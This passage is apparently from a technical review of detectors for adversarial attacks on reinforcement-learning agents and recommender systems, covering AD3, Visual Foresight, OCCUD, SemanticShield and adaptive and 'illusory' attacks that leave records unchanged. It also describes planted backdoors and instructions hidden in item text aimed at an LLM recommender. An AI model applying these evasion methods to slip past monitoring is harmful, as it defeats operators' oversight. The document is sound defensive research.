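AD3 caught every attack on all three Pong agents and had perfect scores in 12 of the 15 Freeway tests. The attacks it missed in Freeway had changed few of the agent's actions, sometimes only 20% to 30%, and the agent still scored well. Breakout was harder because an attacked game can end after 112 steps, before the counts stabilise. AD3 did worst on the DQN agent in Breakout under OSFW(U), where precision and recall were both 0.2.

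Tekgul and Marchal report no false-positive rates, and their precision figures give only a rough idea of those rates because each score comes from ten games. For the DQN agent in Breakout, precision was 0.7 and recall 1.0 against the other four attacks. If the test included as many clean games as attacked ones, AD3 raised a false alarm in about four out of ten clean games. The perfect scores in Pong don't rule out frequent false alarms, because a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of clean games would still have a 6% chance of flagging none in a sample of ten.

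The threshold rule gives a better estimate for Pong. If clean games all resemble one another, a new game has a 1 in 25 chance of producing a larger divergence than any of the 24 before it, so AD3 should raise a false alarm in at most 4% of clean Pong games.

The detector also depends partly on attack examples. Tekgul and Marchal chose its settings by searching for the best F1 score, and calculating that score requires attacked games.

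AD3 is designed for attacks that continue throughout a game. Its designers acknowledge that an attacker could avoid it by interfering less often, but say such an attack would do less damage. However, the strategically timed attack on Atari games did as much damage as a constant one while altering only about a quarter of the steps. A timed attack like this would change about as few actions as the Freeway attacks that AD3 missed, but do much more harm. None of the five attacks used to test AD3 was timed this way. The survey by Wu and colleagues also describes AD3 as less sensitive to infrequent or targeted attacks, and warns of many false alarms in short tasks.

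### Predicting the next input

An older method doesn't need a long run of actions, because it makes a new prediction at every step. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the next frame of a game from the previous frames and the agent's actions. The agent's policy computes action probabilities for both the predicted frame and the frame the agent receives. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the agent acts on the predicted frame instead.

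Suppose the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the predicted frame. If it gives them 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1 on the real frame, the absolute differences add up to 0.1. If it gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 instead, the differences add up to 1.2, out of a maximum of 2.

The predictor learned from a million frames of each of five Atari games. The attacks altered a random half of the steps. The detector did better than three methods from image recognition that examine one frame at a time. An attack counted only if it changed the agent's action, so harmless attempts could not inflate the score. In Pong, a more accurate predictor also made a better detector.

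The method assumes that changes designed to fool the policy hardly affect the predictor. Tekgul and Marchal tested their own version of Visual Foresight on DQN agents. In Pong, the agent again won by 21 points under FGSM, but it roughly broke even under UAP-S and UAP-O and lost by about 20 under OSFW and OSFW(U). The last four attacks probably did more damage because they repeatedly add the same pattern. The predictor may copy that pattern from earlier frames into its prediction, so the policy makes the same mistake on the predicted and actual frames. FGSM's pattern changes with each state, so it is harder to copy.

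An attacker can also target the predictor. In *BadWorld*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2026) attacked models that generate video of what would follow from a single image and a user's actions. Imperceptible changes to the image made the generated video collapse. This result weakens the assumption that a predictor is safe, but it doesn't show that Visual Foresight would fail in the same way, because Lin's predictor differs from those models.

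A detector can also check the input directly. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, trained a network to compress and then reconstruct sequences of normal sensor readings from five simulated robots. Because the network has learned only normal sequences, it reconstructs altered ones badly, and the detector flags an attack when the error in any single reading is large. It missed fewer than 4% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 5% of clean readings.

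Those false alarms do little harm, because the robot keeps moving and a second network replaces the suspicious reading with a cleaned-up version. Without an attack, the defended robots kept 91% to 100% of their usual reward. However, the second network was trained on examples of two attacks. One of the robots has 376 readings, close to the 400 numbers in PGPR's state. But PGPR's normal sequences may be harder to learn, because its state jumps from one node's vector to another's, while a robot's joints move smoothly.

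More recent work relies less on clean data. Some of it concerns *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and triggers later. *PolicyGuard* (2026) draws its validation data equally from normal and backdoored agents. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes a defence that needs neither clean data nor access to the agent's parameters, which would suit an operator who can't be sure any of their logs are clean.

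*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that existing detectors work only against attacks that manipulate the agent's environment, not against those by extra participants who mislead the agent through their own behaviour. Fake accounts on a shopping site more closely resemble the second kind of attack.

### Too many items to count

No one seems to have tested AD3 or Visual Foresight on a recommender. The detection studies in Wu and colleagues' survey use games and other simulations, none of which is a recommender.

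AD3 would have trouble with a large catalogue. Six possible actions, as in Pong, give 36 ordered pairs, but 10,000 items give 100 million. The counts would also be very noisy. With k actions and n steps, chance alone produces a divergence of roughly k(k − 1) / 2n, provided n is large enough for every pair to appear. For six actions and 400 steps, that is about 0.04. To match that with 10,000 items, AD3 would need about 1.3 billion recommendations.

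A large service could collect that many by pooling 13 million sessions of 100 tracks each. But an attack on a few listeners would have almost no effect on the pooled data. In the example of the agent that moves up and down, if only 1% of the pooled games were under attack, the divergence would fall from 0.38 to about 0.00005.

The alternative is to group the items, for instance by genre. By the same formula, a session of 100 tracks supports only three groups at Pong's noise level, and even 20 groups would take about 5,000 tracks. AD3's waiting period is also a problem, because the 600 steps it needs in Pong would take a listener six such sessions.

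Grouping also hides some attacks completely. If a seller makes the recommender replace one shampoo with another, the sequence of groups stays the same. On PGPR, an operator could count the types of link each walk follows, such as "purchased" and then "described by this word". These counts might reveal an attack that sends walks to feature words instead of products, but not one that sends them to the wrong product.

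Visual Foresight has a different problem, because a listener's next response is much harder to predict than the next frame of Pong, which follows almost entirely from the previous frames and the agent's action. If listeners like one recommended track in ten, the best single prediction is always "no like", so a genuine like makes the real state differ from the predicted one. The detector raises an alarm if this difference changes the policy's recommendation. It would therefore tend to flag the responses the recommender learns most from. A predictor could instead give probabilities for several responses, but a fake like would then look as normal as a real one.

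PGPR is an exception, because its state consists entirely of stored vectors. An operator could compare the vectors the policy received with a protected copy, without predicting anything. If the copy is safe, this should catch any change to the state, including the six attacks on PGPR, without false alarms. It would not detect fake clicks, which would appear in the operator's own records as ordinary data.

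### When honest behaviour changes

A Pong agent's behaviour stays the same unless someone retrains it, and the game never gains a new action, but a shop adds products all the time. If an item appears after AD3 has made its record, the recorded probability q is zero and the divergence becomes infinite. The operator could give unseen pairs a small probability or assign new items to existing groups, but would still have to update the record whenever the mix of products changed.

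Shoppers' tastes also change. Suppose that for most of the year, another toy follows a recommended toy 30% of the time, but in December this rises to 60%. The divergence for that pair of outcomes is about 0.19, half that of the attack in the earlier example. AD3 could then raise false alarms for thousands of shoppers at once. The estimate of at most 4% false alarms in Pong depends on new games resembling old ones, so it doesn't apply here.

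The recommender may cause some of this change itself. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) discusses criticism of reinforcement-learning recommenders for shifting users' preferences. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the example of a simulated listener whose liking for Band C grows with their liking for Band B. A recommender could learn to play Band B until the listener liked Band C enough, then switch to it. Its recommendations would then differ from those in an early record, although nobody had attacked it.

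Refreshing the record every month would reduce these false alarms, but an attack that lasted a month would then become part of the record. An operator could instead compare each session with others from the same day. The December rush would then cause fewer false alarms because it affects most shoppers at once, and an attack on a few accounts could still stand out. This comparison would miss an attack that changed everybody's recommendations, such as one that poisoned the training data.

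A busy service has many more sessions from which to set a threshold than the 24 games AD3 used, but its logs may already contain attacks. If the threshold is the largest divergence in the logs, as it was for Pong, one badly distorted session can raise it for everyone. Setting the threshold at a lower percentile would avoid this but cause more false alarms.

### The nearest test on a recommender

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that extended the PGPR detector, describe a related method called InterSAD in *Interactive System-wise Anomaly Detection*. It has been tested in simulation with fake users. InterSAD learns without labels and judges the users rather than the recommender's choices. It chooses which items to show so that users respond as similarly as possible. Because most users are genuine, this mainly makes the genuine users' responses more alike, so the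 fake users stand out.

The test used VirtualTaobao, a simulator of shoppers on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. It had 10,000 users, 1% of them fake, and showed each user 200 items in ten rounds. When the fake users gave false responses to 0.5% of items, InterSAD had an AUROC of 0.9975, compared with 0.737 for the best method that showed random items.

At that score, an average of about 25 of the 9,900 genuine users would look more suspicious than a given fake one. That is far fewer false alarms than the PGPR detector would raise at the same prevalence. The result is surprisingly good, though, because if the 0.5% refers to the items shown, each fake user gave only about one false response in 200, which leaves very little to detect.

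Simulated shoppers probably also behave more alike than real ones, which would make the fakes easier to spot. InterSAD chooses items to test users, so a shop using it would have to show people 200 items not chosen to suit them.

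## Detectors that look for the users behind false feedback

False clicks come from accounts, so a detector can examine the accounts instead of the recommendations. If it finds a fake account, the operator can discard all the feedback that account sent. The detector can also judge an account from many responses rather than one. But it can't judge an account until the account has sent some feedback, and a little false feedback may already be enough to change what a recommender that learns from it suggests.

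### Comparing a user with similar users

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization*, built a detector called OCCUD into a bandit that recommends to many users. They are a different team from those behind the PGPR detector and InterSAD, but two of them also worked on the attack on ranked lists by Zuo and colleagues. According to the lead author's thesis, *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, 2025), the motive was bot detection, a problem that collaborators at Adobe Research suggested.

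Each item has a known vector x, and each user has an unknown taste vector θ. The reward is

r = xᵀθ + η + c

Here xᵀθ is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors, η is random noise, and c is the false part of the feedback, which is always zero for an honest user. A *corrupted user* mostly behaves like an honest one but sometimes adds a non-zero c.

The recommender sorts users into groups with similar tastes. It starts by linking every pair of users and removes a link when its estimates of the two users' tastes differ by more than a margin. Users who remain connected, directly or through others, form a group, and the recommender pools their feedback to learn faster.

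It keeps two kinds of estimate. The plain one is an ordinary regression that finds the θ that best predicts a user's rewards. The weighted one gives less weight to a response when the system has little earlier feedback from that user on similar items. This helps because a false response does the most damage where there is little other feedback to outweigh it. Wang and colleagues instead justify the weighting by saying that such uncertain responses are probably corrupted, but an honest user's first response to a new kind of item is just as uncertain.

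OCCUD flags a user when the distance between the user's plain estimate and the group's weighted estimate exceeds this threshold:

(√(d ln(1 + T_u/λd) + 2 ln(1/δ)) + √λ) / √(m_u + λ) + (√(d ln(1 + T_g/λd) + 2 ln(1/δ)) + √λ + αC) / √m_g

The first fraction allows for random error in the user's estimate and the second for error in the group's. T_u and T_g are the numbers of responses from the user and the group, and d is the length of the vectors. m_u and m_g measure how much feedback there is on the least explored kind of item. C is the largest total amount of false feedback expected, α controls the weighting, λ keeps the regression stable, and δ sets how often the rule may go wrong.

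Suppose tracks have only two features, acoustic and electronic, and the group's weighted estimate is (0.6, 0.2). A corrupted user responds honestly to 50 acoustic tracks but adds 0.5 to the reward for 40 of 50 electronic tracks, which raises the average reward for electronic tracks from 0.2 to 0.6. The thresholds in this table are made up, but they shrink at about the rate the formula implies.

| User | Plain estimate | Distance from group | Threshold | Flagged? |
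|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 50 tracks of each kind | (0.55, 0.28) | 0.09 | 0.30 | No |
| Corrupted, 50 tracks of each kind | (0.60, 0.60) | 0.40 | 0.30 | Yes |
| The same corrupted user after 450 more honest responses to each kind | (0.60, 0.24) | 0.04 | 0.09 | No |

The last row shows that a corrupted user can get off the list by giving honest responses for long enough. This happens because the effect of the 40 false responses is inversely proportional to the total number of responses, while the threshold is inversely proportional only to its square root.

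### The assumptions behind OCCUD

The theory assumes that few users are corrupted and that the total size of their false feedback is at most C. An operator who doesn't know C can set it to the square root of the number of rounds, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. In the earlier two-product example, an attacker needed to delete only about 100 clicks in a million rounds, well within this limit. A click farm that supplied a sixth of all traffic would far exceed it.

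The other assumptions are less realistic. Everyone in a group must have exactly the same taste, and the tastes of different groups must differ by at least a fixed amount. Real tastes vary more gradually, so any border between groups would put some honest users on the wrong side. The theory also assumes that the user in each round is picked uniformly at random from a fixed population. On a real platform, some people visit daily and others once a year, and new accounts appear all the time. Someone running fake accounts can open them together, use them heavily for a week and abandon them. Finally, the items must come at random from a fixed, varied collection, so that the recommender learns about every aspect of users' tastes.

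Wang and colleagues point out that most of these assumptions are standard in research on grouping users in bandits. But the assumptions matter more for detection, because a grouping error that leads to a few poor recommendations can also make an honest user look corrupted.

Fake accounts that lie consistently may also escape detection. If 50 accounts always like the same product and ignore everything else, their feedback fits a single taste vector, and the recommender could put them in a separate group. Their plain estimates would then match the group's, and OCCUD would flag none of them. The theory rules this out by assuming a limit on the total amount of false feedback, so that corrupted users must behave honestly most of the time.

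### What the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues state that, once the groups are correct, any user OCCUD flags is corrupted with probability at least 1 − 5δ. That is a claim about precision, but their proof bounds the false-positive rate, showing that the rule flags any given honest user with probability at most 5δ. With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 users, of whom 100 are corrupted, this bound allows up to 495 false alarms on average, nearly five times the number of corrupted users. An operator can choose a much smaller δ, since the threshold depends on it only logarithmically.

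The guarantee does not cover missed attacks. A program that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

The guarantee also applies only after enough rounds for the recommender to have sorted every user into the right group. For the synthetic test described below, with 1,000 users and vectors of 50 numbers, the paper's formula requires at least 6 billion rounds, even if every unknown quantity has its most favourable value. The test lasted one million rounds, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Formulas like this usually overestimate the number of rounds needed by a lot, so the groups may have been right much sooner.

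The threshold is also very high in 50 dimensions. After a million rounds, each user has given about 1,000 responses. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the first fraction alone is at least 2.9, but two true taste vectors are at most 2 apart, so the rule would flag hardly anyone. The detection scores probably come from smaller constants, or from ranking users by their distance from the group.

### How well it found corrupted users

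The tests used one synthetic dataset and three built from real ratings, and each ran for a million rounds. On MovieLens, the researchers chose the corrupted users themselves. On Amazon, they counted reviewers as corrupted if fewer than 20% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", so this group may include poor writers as well as fraudsters. Yelp's data came with labels.

The researchers simulated the feedback in all four tests. They turned the ratings into taste and item vectors and computed rewards from these. Corrupted users reversed the sign of their rewards for the first 20,000 rounds and then behaved honestly. The researchers used the real labels only to choose which users were corrupted.

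The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance. The baseline, GCUD, uses the same groups but compares each user's *weighted* estimate with the group's. It also takes the share of corrupted users as an input.

| Data | Users | Corrupted | OCCUD, round 200,000 | OCCUD, round 1,000,000 | GCUD, round 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 10% | 0.599 | 0.855 | 0.502 |
| MovieLens | 1,000 | 10% | 0.650 | 0.850 | 0.492 |
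| Amazon | 1,400 | 3.5% | 0.639 | 0.840 | 0.518 |
| Yelp | 2,000 | 30.9% | 0.452 | 0.628 | 0.510 |

GCUD did no better than chance. This supports keeping an unweighted estimate, because the weighting that protects the recommender also makes corrupted users harder to detect.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the AUROC of 0.855 that OCCUD can identify most of the corrupted users, but AUROC doesn't show this. On the Amazon data, the AUROC of 0.840 means that, on average, about 216 of the 1,351 honest users would look more suspicious than a corrupted user, and only 49 users were corrupted. Yelp has the worst scores and the largest share of corrupted users, which fits poorly with the assumption that few users are corrupted.

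The rise in the scores is surprising because false responses became a smaller share of corrupted users' feedback over time. On the synthetic data, a corrupted user gave about 20 false responses, which made up 10% of their feedback at round 200,000 and 2% at the end. The most likely explanation is that the groups became more accurate, but the paper doesn't report their accuracy.

These scores also don't show whether OCCUD could have caught anyone in time to prevent damage, because the first was measured 180,000 rounds after the attack ended. A much simpler check might have caught corrupted users in time. In the synthetic data, honest rewards average about 0.5 and reversed ones about −0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, which is about the most the model allows, flagging everyone whose first 20 responses average below zero would catch about 99% of corrupted users and wrongly flag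 about 1% of honest ones. That check works only for this attack, but it suggests that the attack was easy to detect. The attack was also unrealistic for a shop, where the worst response a user can give is usually not to click.

The recommender itself lost less reward than all six rival bandits on every dataset, although its lead was smaller on Amazon, which had the fewest corrupted users. It doesn't use OCCUD's flags, so its lead came from tolerating false feedback rather than detecting it.

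### Fake accounts in stored records

Most research on fake accounts concerns recommenders that do not use reinforcement learning. These recommenders fit a model to a stored table of who bought, rated or clicked what. In a *shilling attack*, an attacker adds fake accounts to this table before training. The research is still relevant because many reinforcement-learning recommenders also train on logged feedback, but none of the detection rates below were measured on one.

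Many detectors look for accounts that resemble each other, because one operator tends to create many accounts in the same way. These detectors fail when a hundred sellers each create two or three accounts to promote their own products. Pang, Gao and colleagues (2018) studied this case in *Unorganized Malicious Attacks Detection*. They treat the table of ratings as the sum of a regular part that a few underlying tastes can explain, random noise, and a sparse part that contains the fake ratings. Their method estimates the three parts together, so it doesn't need the fake accounts to resemble each other.

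For example, if similar shoppers' ratings suggest that someone would give a kettle two stars, but they give it five, most of the difference belongs in the sparse part. An honest shopper who liked the kettle would produce the same difference. OCCUD has this weakness too, because both methods treat a departure from the expected taste as a sign of fraud.

*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses information about what the items are, which these methods ignore. It first selects accounts that closely resemble another account or that mostly choose unpopular items. A language model then checks only these accounts, reading the titles and descriptions of everything each one has interacted with and deciding whether the history looks like a real person's.

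Li and colleagues first used Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the reader, with no extra training. They then used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on labelled accounts from six attacks, and penalised it more for missing a fake account than for flagging a genuine one. The smaller model did better than the larger one. The recommender under attack did not use reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over the six attacks, with fake accounts equal to 1% of genuine ones.

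| Data | Best earlier detector: caught / falsely flagged | Llama-3-70B: caught / falsely flagged | SemanticShield: caught / falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 95.0% / 1.59% | 92.7% / 0.72% | 100% / 0.07% |
| MIND news | 86.4% / 1.67% | 86.1% / 0.97% | 99.4% / 0.24% |
| Amazon clothing | 88.9% / 6.46% | 91.6% / 2.29% | 99.7% / 0.51% |

SemanticShield also caught 96.7% to 100% of fake accounts from two attacks that were not in its training data, GOAT and FedRecAttack, and flagged at most 0.51% of genuine users.

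These false-positive rates are much lower than the PGPR detector's 7.8% on beauty products. If 1% of accounts were fake, about 93% of SemanticShield's alarms would be correct on the film data and about 66% on the clothing data. If 0.1% were fake, those shares would fall to about 59% and 16%.

The tests were small, however. Every detection rate reported for SemanticShield is a multiple of one sixtieth, which suggests that each test contained 60 fake accounts. Catching all 60 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. The two unseen attacks, from 2021 and 2022, were also older than one of the attacks in the training data, from 2024. The result shows that the detector doesn't just memorise six attacks, but not how well it would detect attacks designed later.

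The language model probably does so well because the items in these attacks are chosen for their effect on the recommender, regardless of their meaning. A history that mixes unrelated films looks odd to a reader. An attacker could use a language model to choose items that make the history more coherent, but SemanticShield's published tests don't include such an attacker.

Operators who monitor only recommendation quality could easily miss these attacks. On the film data, the attacks reduced the share of held-back items that appeared in users' top 50 from 34.65% to 34.34%. Removing the accounts that SemanticShield flagged raised it to 34.50%. Li and colleagues don't report how much this reduced the promotion of the target items, which would matter to sellers of rival products.

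### Judging the item's text

When a seller attacks through an item's description instead of through accounts, a detector has to judge the text. *GuardAgent* uses a language model to write rules for recognising manipulation and revise them based on its mistakes, which requires correct labels. The detector caught 88% of successful manipulations on Amazon and 68% on Yelp, while wrongly flagging 3% and 1% of genuine texts. Swapped synonyms were harder to detect than typos or promotional phrases, particularly in Yelp's business names, which vary a lot anyway.

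After adapting to six attacks, GuardAgent also detected every example of a seventh. That attack hid instructions to the recommender behind rows of exclamation marks and capital letters, so detecting it was not a demanding test of whether GuardAgent can recognise unfamiliar attacks.

### Attacks that fake-account detectors miss

Researchers who design attacks now test them against detectors. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) present AGAS, which uses language models to coordinate a group of fake accounts. They tested five detectors on AGAS and three earlier attacks. The detectors had F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.93 on the earlier attacks across five datasets, but 0.29 to 0.35 on AGAS.

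The next table compares AGAS with AgentSA, an earlier attack that also uses language models, on a MovieLens dataset. The false-positive rates are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall given in the paper.

| Detector | Recall, AgentSA | Implied false-positive rate | Recall, AGAS | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseDetect | 0.900 | 6% | 0.330 | 59% |
| DHAGCN | 0.890 | 6% | 0.315 | 60% |
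| PCASelectUsers | 0.765 | 3% | 0.285 | 58% |
| GAGE | 0.900 | 5% | 0.295 | 52% |
| MD-CBA | 0.905 | 5% | 0.285 | 53% |

Under AGAS, all five detectors flagged genuine accounts more often than fake ones, which is worse than guessing. Reversing BaseDetect's labels would have caught 67% of the fake accounts while flagging 41% of the genuine ones.

The roughly tenfold rise in the false-positive rate is hard to explain, because genuine users should look much the same in both tests and a detector with fixed settings should flag about as many of them. The researchers may have retrained the detectors for each attack, or the detectors may flag a set share of accounts. The same scores imply that about half of the accounts in the AGAS tests were fake, compared with a third to just under a half in the AgentSA tests. The drop in recall is large enough that AGAS is probably harder to detect, but the F1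 scores don't measure how much harder, since they also depend on false alarms.

Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, offer weaker evidence for their attack, DLDA. They compare fake and real accounts on several measures of how unusual an account looks, but without detection rates. On a smaller MovieLens dataset, DLDA's accounts looked more ordinary than real users on most of the measures. On one measure, which gives higher scores to more typical accounts, DLDA's accounts averaged 0.82 and real users 0.69.

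An older attack called AUSH scored 0.87 on the same measure, so these averages don't show that DLDA is harder to detect than earlier attacks. The spread of the scores may matter more, because the variance for real users was about 23 times that for DLDA's accounts and about 120 times that for AUSH's. The fake accounts were all typical in much the same way, while some real users are unusual. A detector that looked for groups of very average accounts might catch the fake ones, though the figures appear to come from only nine fake accounts per attack.

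Li and colleagues, who were not promoting a new attack, also found that a detection rate measured on a single attack can be misleading. On the film data, GAGE, one of the detectors that AGAS weakened, caught all the fake accounts from one older attack, 47% from another and none from three others.

Published detection rates should therefore be read alongside the attacks used to measure them. High scores on older attacks are good evidence that a detector will stop people who reuse those attacks, who may include many real fraudsters, but poor evidence that it will stop someone who designs an attack after the detector appears. SemanticShield has near-perfect scores but hasn't been tested against such an attack, although the test would be fairly easy to run because both Li and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues have released their code.

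## What remains detectable when the attacker plans for the detector

SemanticShield and the PGPR detector both caught attacks that were missing from their training data, but nobody had designed those attacks to evade them. An *adaptive attacker* knows that a detector is in place and chooses the attack accordingly. A detector's score against such an attacker can be very different from its score on attacks that are only unfamiliar. For example, a detector that catches 99 of 100 kinds of attack scores very well on average, but an attacker who knows which kind gets through will use it every time.

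### Ten published detectors

The best-known example comes from research on altered images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against three kinds of attacker. One did not know the detector existed, one knew how it was built and trained, and one knew everything about it, including its parameters.

All ten detectors failed against the fully informed attacker. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two made it much harder, but only on simple images.

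Three of the ten detectors used a second network trained on clean and altered examples, as the PGPR detector does. On images of handwritten digits, two of these three caught nearly every example made with FGSM or JSMA, and at least 98% of those made with a stronger attack. Once the attacker took the detector into account, the attack succeeded every time with only 10% to 13% more alteration to the images.

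Another detector ran the image classifier many times with random parts switched off and checked whether the answers agreed. It still caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it. Their redesigned attack succeeded 98% of the time, although it had to alter the digit images 80% more. A weak attempt at evasion can therefore make a detector look much safer than it is.

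Wang and colleagues cite this work in their 2022 article on PGPR and acknowledge that many detectors are vulnerable to attacks aimed at them, but neither they nor Cao and colleagues report an adaptive test. Carlini and Wagner also advise against relying on FGSM and JSMA, because most detectors that catch these attacks fail against stronger ones. Four of the six attacks on PGPR are versions of FGSM or JSMA.

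The PGPR detector might not fail as badly as the image detectors. An attacker can adjust a picture in tiny steps until the detector's score falls, but the PGPR detector takes only chains of real nodes as input, and the attacker can influence those only by steering PGPR's choices. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps the detector.

### Attacks that leave the record unchanged

Some attacks are undetectable even in principle if the detector has only the system's own record to go on. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, studied programs that act on a series of observations while an attacker alters those observations. The detector sees the sequence of observations and actions, but not the true state of the world. Franzmeyer and colleagues measure how detectable an attack is by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), as AD3 does for pairs of actions. Here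 it sums p × ln(p / q) over whole sequences, where p is the probability of a sequence without an attack and q is its probability under attack. The divergence limits every possible detector. If F is the false-positive rate and R is the recall, then:

F ln(F / R) + (1 − F) ln((1 − F) / (1 − R)) ≤ KL

If the divergence is zero, R must equal F, so a detector flags attacked sequences exactly as often as clean ones. Franzmeyer and colleagues call such an attack a *perfect illusory attack*.

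If the divergence between normal and attacked sessions is 0.1 per session, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most about 13% of attacked sessions. Divergence adds up over independent sessions, so a detector that judges ten sessions together could catch up to about 65% of attacked groups at the same false-positive rate. An attack therefore becomes easier to detect the longer it lasts, unless its divergence is zero.

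A made-up music feed with two steps shows how a harmful attack can leave no trace. The feed asks each listener whether they want jazz or rock, and 75% choose jazz. It plays a track in that genre, then a second track in the same genre, by the same artist if the listener finished the first and by a different artist if not. Listeners finish 80% of tracks in the genre they asked for and 10% of tracks in the other.

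A careless attacker reverses every request, while a careful one reverses the requests of all the rock listeners but only a third of the jazz listeners, so 75% of the recorded requests are still for jazz. For the listeners whose requests are reversed, the careful attacker also replaces the true response to the track with an invented one, which is "finished" 80% of the time.

| What the feed records | No attack | Careless attack | Careful attack |
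|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz, finished | 60% | 2.5% | 60% |
| Jazz, skipped | 15% | 22.5% | 15% |
| Rock, finished | 20% | 7.5% | 20% |
| Rock, skipped | 5% | 67.5% | 5% |
| **Tracks listeners really finish** | 80% | 10% | 45% |

The feed chooses tracks based only on what it records, so its choices also follow the usual pattern under the careful attack. No detector that reads this record can do better than chance, even though listeners finish only 45% of the tracks instead of 80%.

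### What people and automated detectors noticed

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on programs that balance a pole on a cart (CartPole), hold a pendulum upright, or move one of two simulated robots (HalfCheetah and Hopper). They trained their detector on unattacked runs and set its threshold to flag about 3% of clean runs. The table compares an earlier attack, SA-MDP, with an illusory attack that allows a small divergence and with a perfect one. Each cell gives the program's reward and the share of runs flagged.

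| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | Illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 / 3.2% | 9 / 100% | 11 / 3.7% | 30 / 3.1% |
| Pendulum | −189 / 3.2% | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 3.6% | −1,205 / 3.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3.1% | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 6 / 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958 / 2.8% | −762 / 95.6% | −261 / 1.6% | 679 / 3.1% |

As the theory predicts, the detector flagged perfect illusory attacks about as often as clean runs. The last two columns are not quite comparable, because the perfect attack could change the observations by up to five times as much. This probably explains why it did more damage on the pendulum despite the stricter rule.

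The researchers estimated the 0% rate for HalfCheetah from 1,000 runs, whereas about 30 of 1,000 clean runs would have set off the alarm. The attack therefore did change the distribution, by making the runs look more normal than clean ones. A detector that also flagged suspiciously normal runs might have caught it.

Ten graduate students also watched short clips of the pole and the pendulum, and marked those where the system seemed different from the one in an unattacked introductory video. They marked 81% of clips under SA-MDP, 32% under the illusory attack and 34% with no attack. Ten people are too few to show that the last two rates are really equal. The pole clips were only ten frames long, so longer clips might have revealed more.

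### What the attacker needs, and what the record leaves out

To carry out a perfect illusory attack, the attacker must see the true state, keep track of everything the program has observed and done, and be able to rewrite every observation. They must also know how the world normally responds to each action, so that they can invent believable responses. In the experiments, the attacker had the simulator's rules. For the illusory attacks that allow some divergence, they also practised against a fixed copy of the program for four million steps.

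Someone attacking a shop would have to predict how genuine customers respond to each recommendation, which even the shop can't do very well. Every error in the imitation increases the divergence. Malware on a customer's device or an intruder in the shop's servers might be able to rewrite the responses, but a click farm couldn't, because it doesn't control real customers.

The limit also assumes that the program receives no separate reward signal while it runs. Businesses usually have other information:

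- **A second record of the same events.** In the music example, the server that streams the audio could log how much of each track it sent. Without an attack, the two records would agree. Under the careful attack, they would disagree about the first track in at least 35% of sessions. Payments can expose invented purchases in the same way, and a protected copy of PGPR's vectors would expose altered ones.
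- **Information about the account.** A second record doesn't help against a click farm, because its accounts really do play the tracks. The age of an account, its past purchases and the payment card behind it could help. An attacker can build up a convincing history too, but this takes time and money.
- **Confirmation by another channel.** A service could email a sample of customers to ask whether they made the choices on record.

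These suggestions follow from the argument, but the experiments didn't test them. Franzmeyer and colleagues call more generally for better anomaly detectors and effective defences in hardware and the wider system. Any extra source also has to be out of the attacker's reach, since an intruder who can rewrite both records can make them agree.

### The cost of staying hidden

An attacker who wants to avoid alarms has fewer options, so a detector can reduce the damage even if it never raises an alarm. The careful attacker in the music example can mislead only half of the listeners. If 95% of listeners wanted jazz, a hidden attack could mislead only 10% of all listeners, because the attacker must balance each reversed jazz request with a reversed rock request.

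The amount of damage an attacker gives up to avoid detection varies a lot between tasks. In the table above, the perfect illusory attack did 96% as much damage as SA-MDP on CartPole but only 16% as much on Hopper.

Bandits allow a more exact answer. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, gave the recommender a test of its own feedback. After n showings of an item, it puts a margin on either side of the item's average reward:

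β(n) = σ √(2 ln(π² N n² / 3δ) / n)

Here σ measures the noise in the rewards, N is the number of items, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of any false alarm in the whole run. The margin shrinks as evidence builds up. Without an attack, every range calculated for an item should contain its true average, so the recommender raises an alarm if an item's ranges have no value in common.

With the settings in the paper's experiments (σ = 0.1, N = 10, δ = 0.05), the margin is 0.36 after one showing. If an item's first reward is 0.8, an attacker can't hold its average below 0.44 for long without setting off the alarm. The attacker could therefore promote a target whose average is 0.5, but not one whose average is 0.3.

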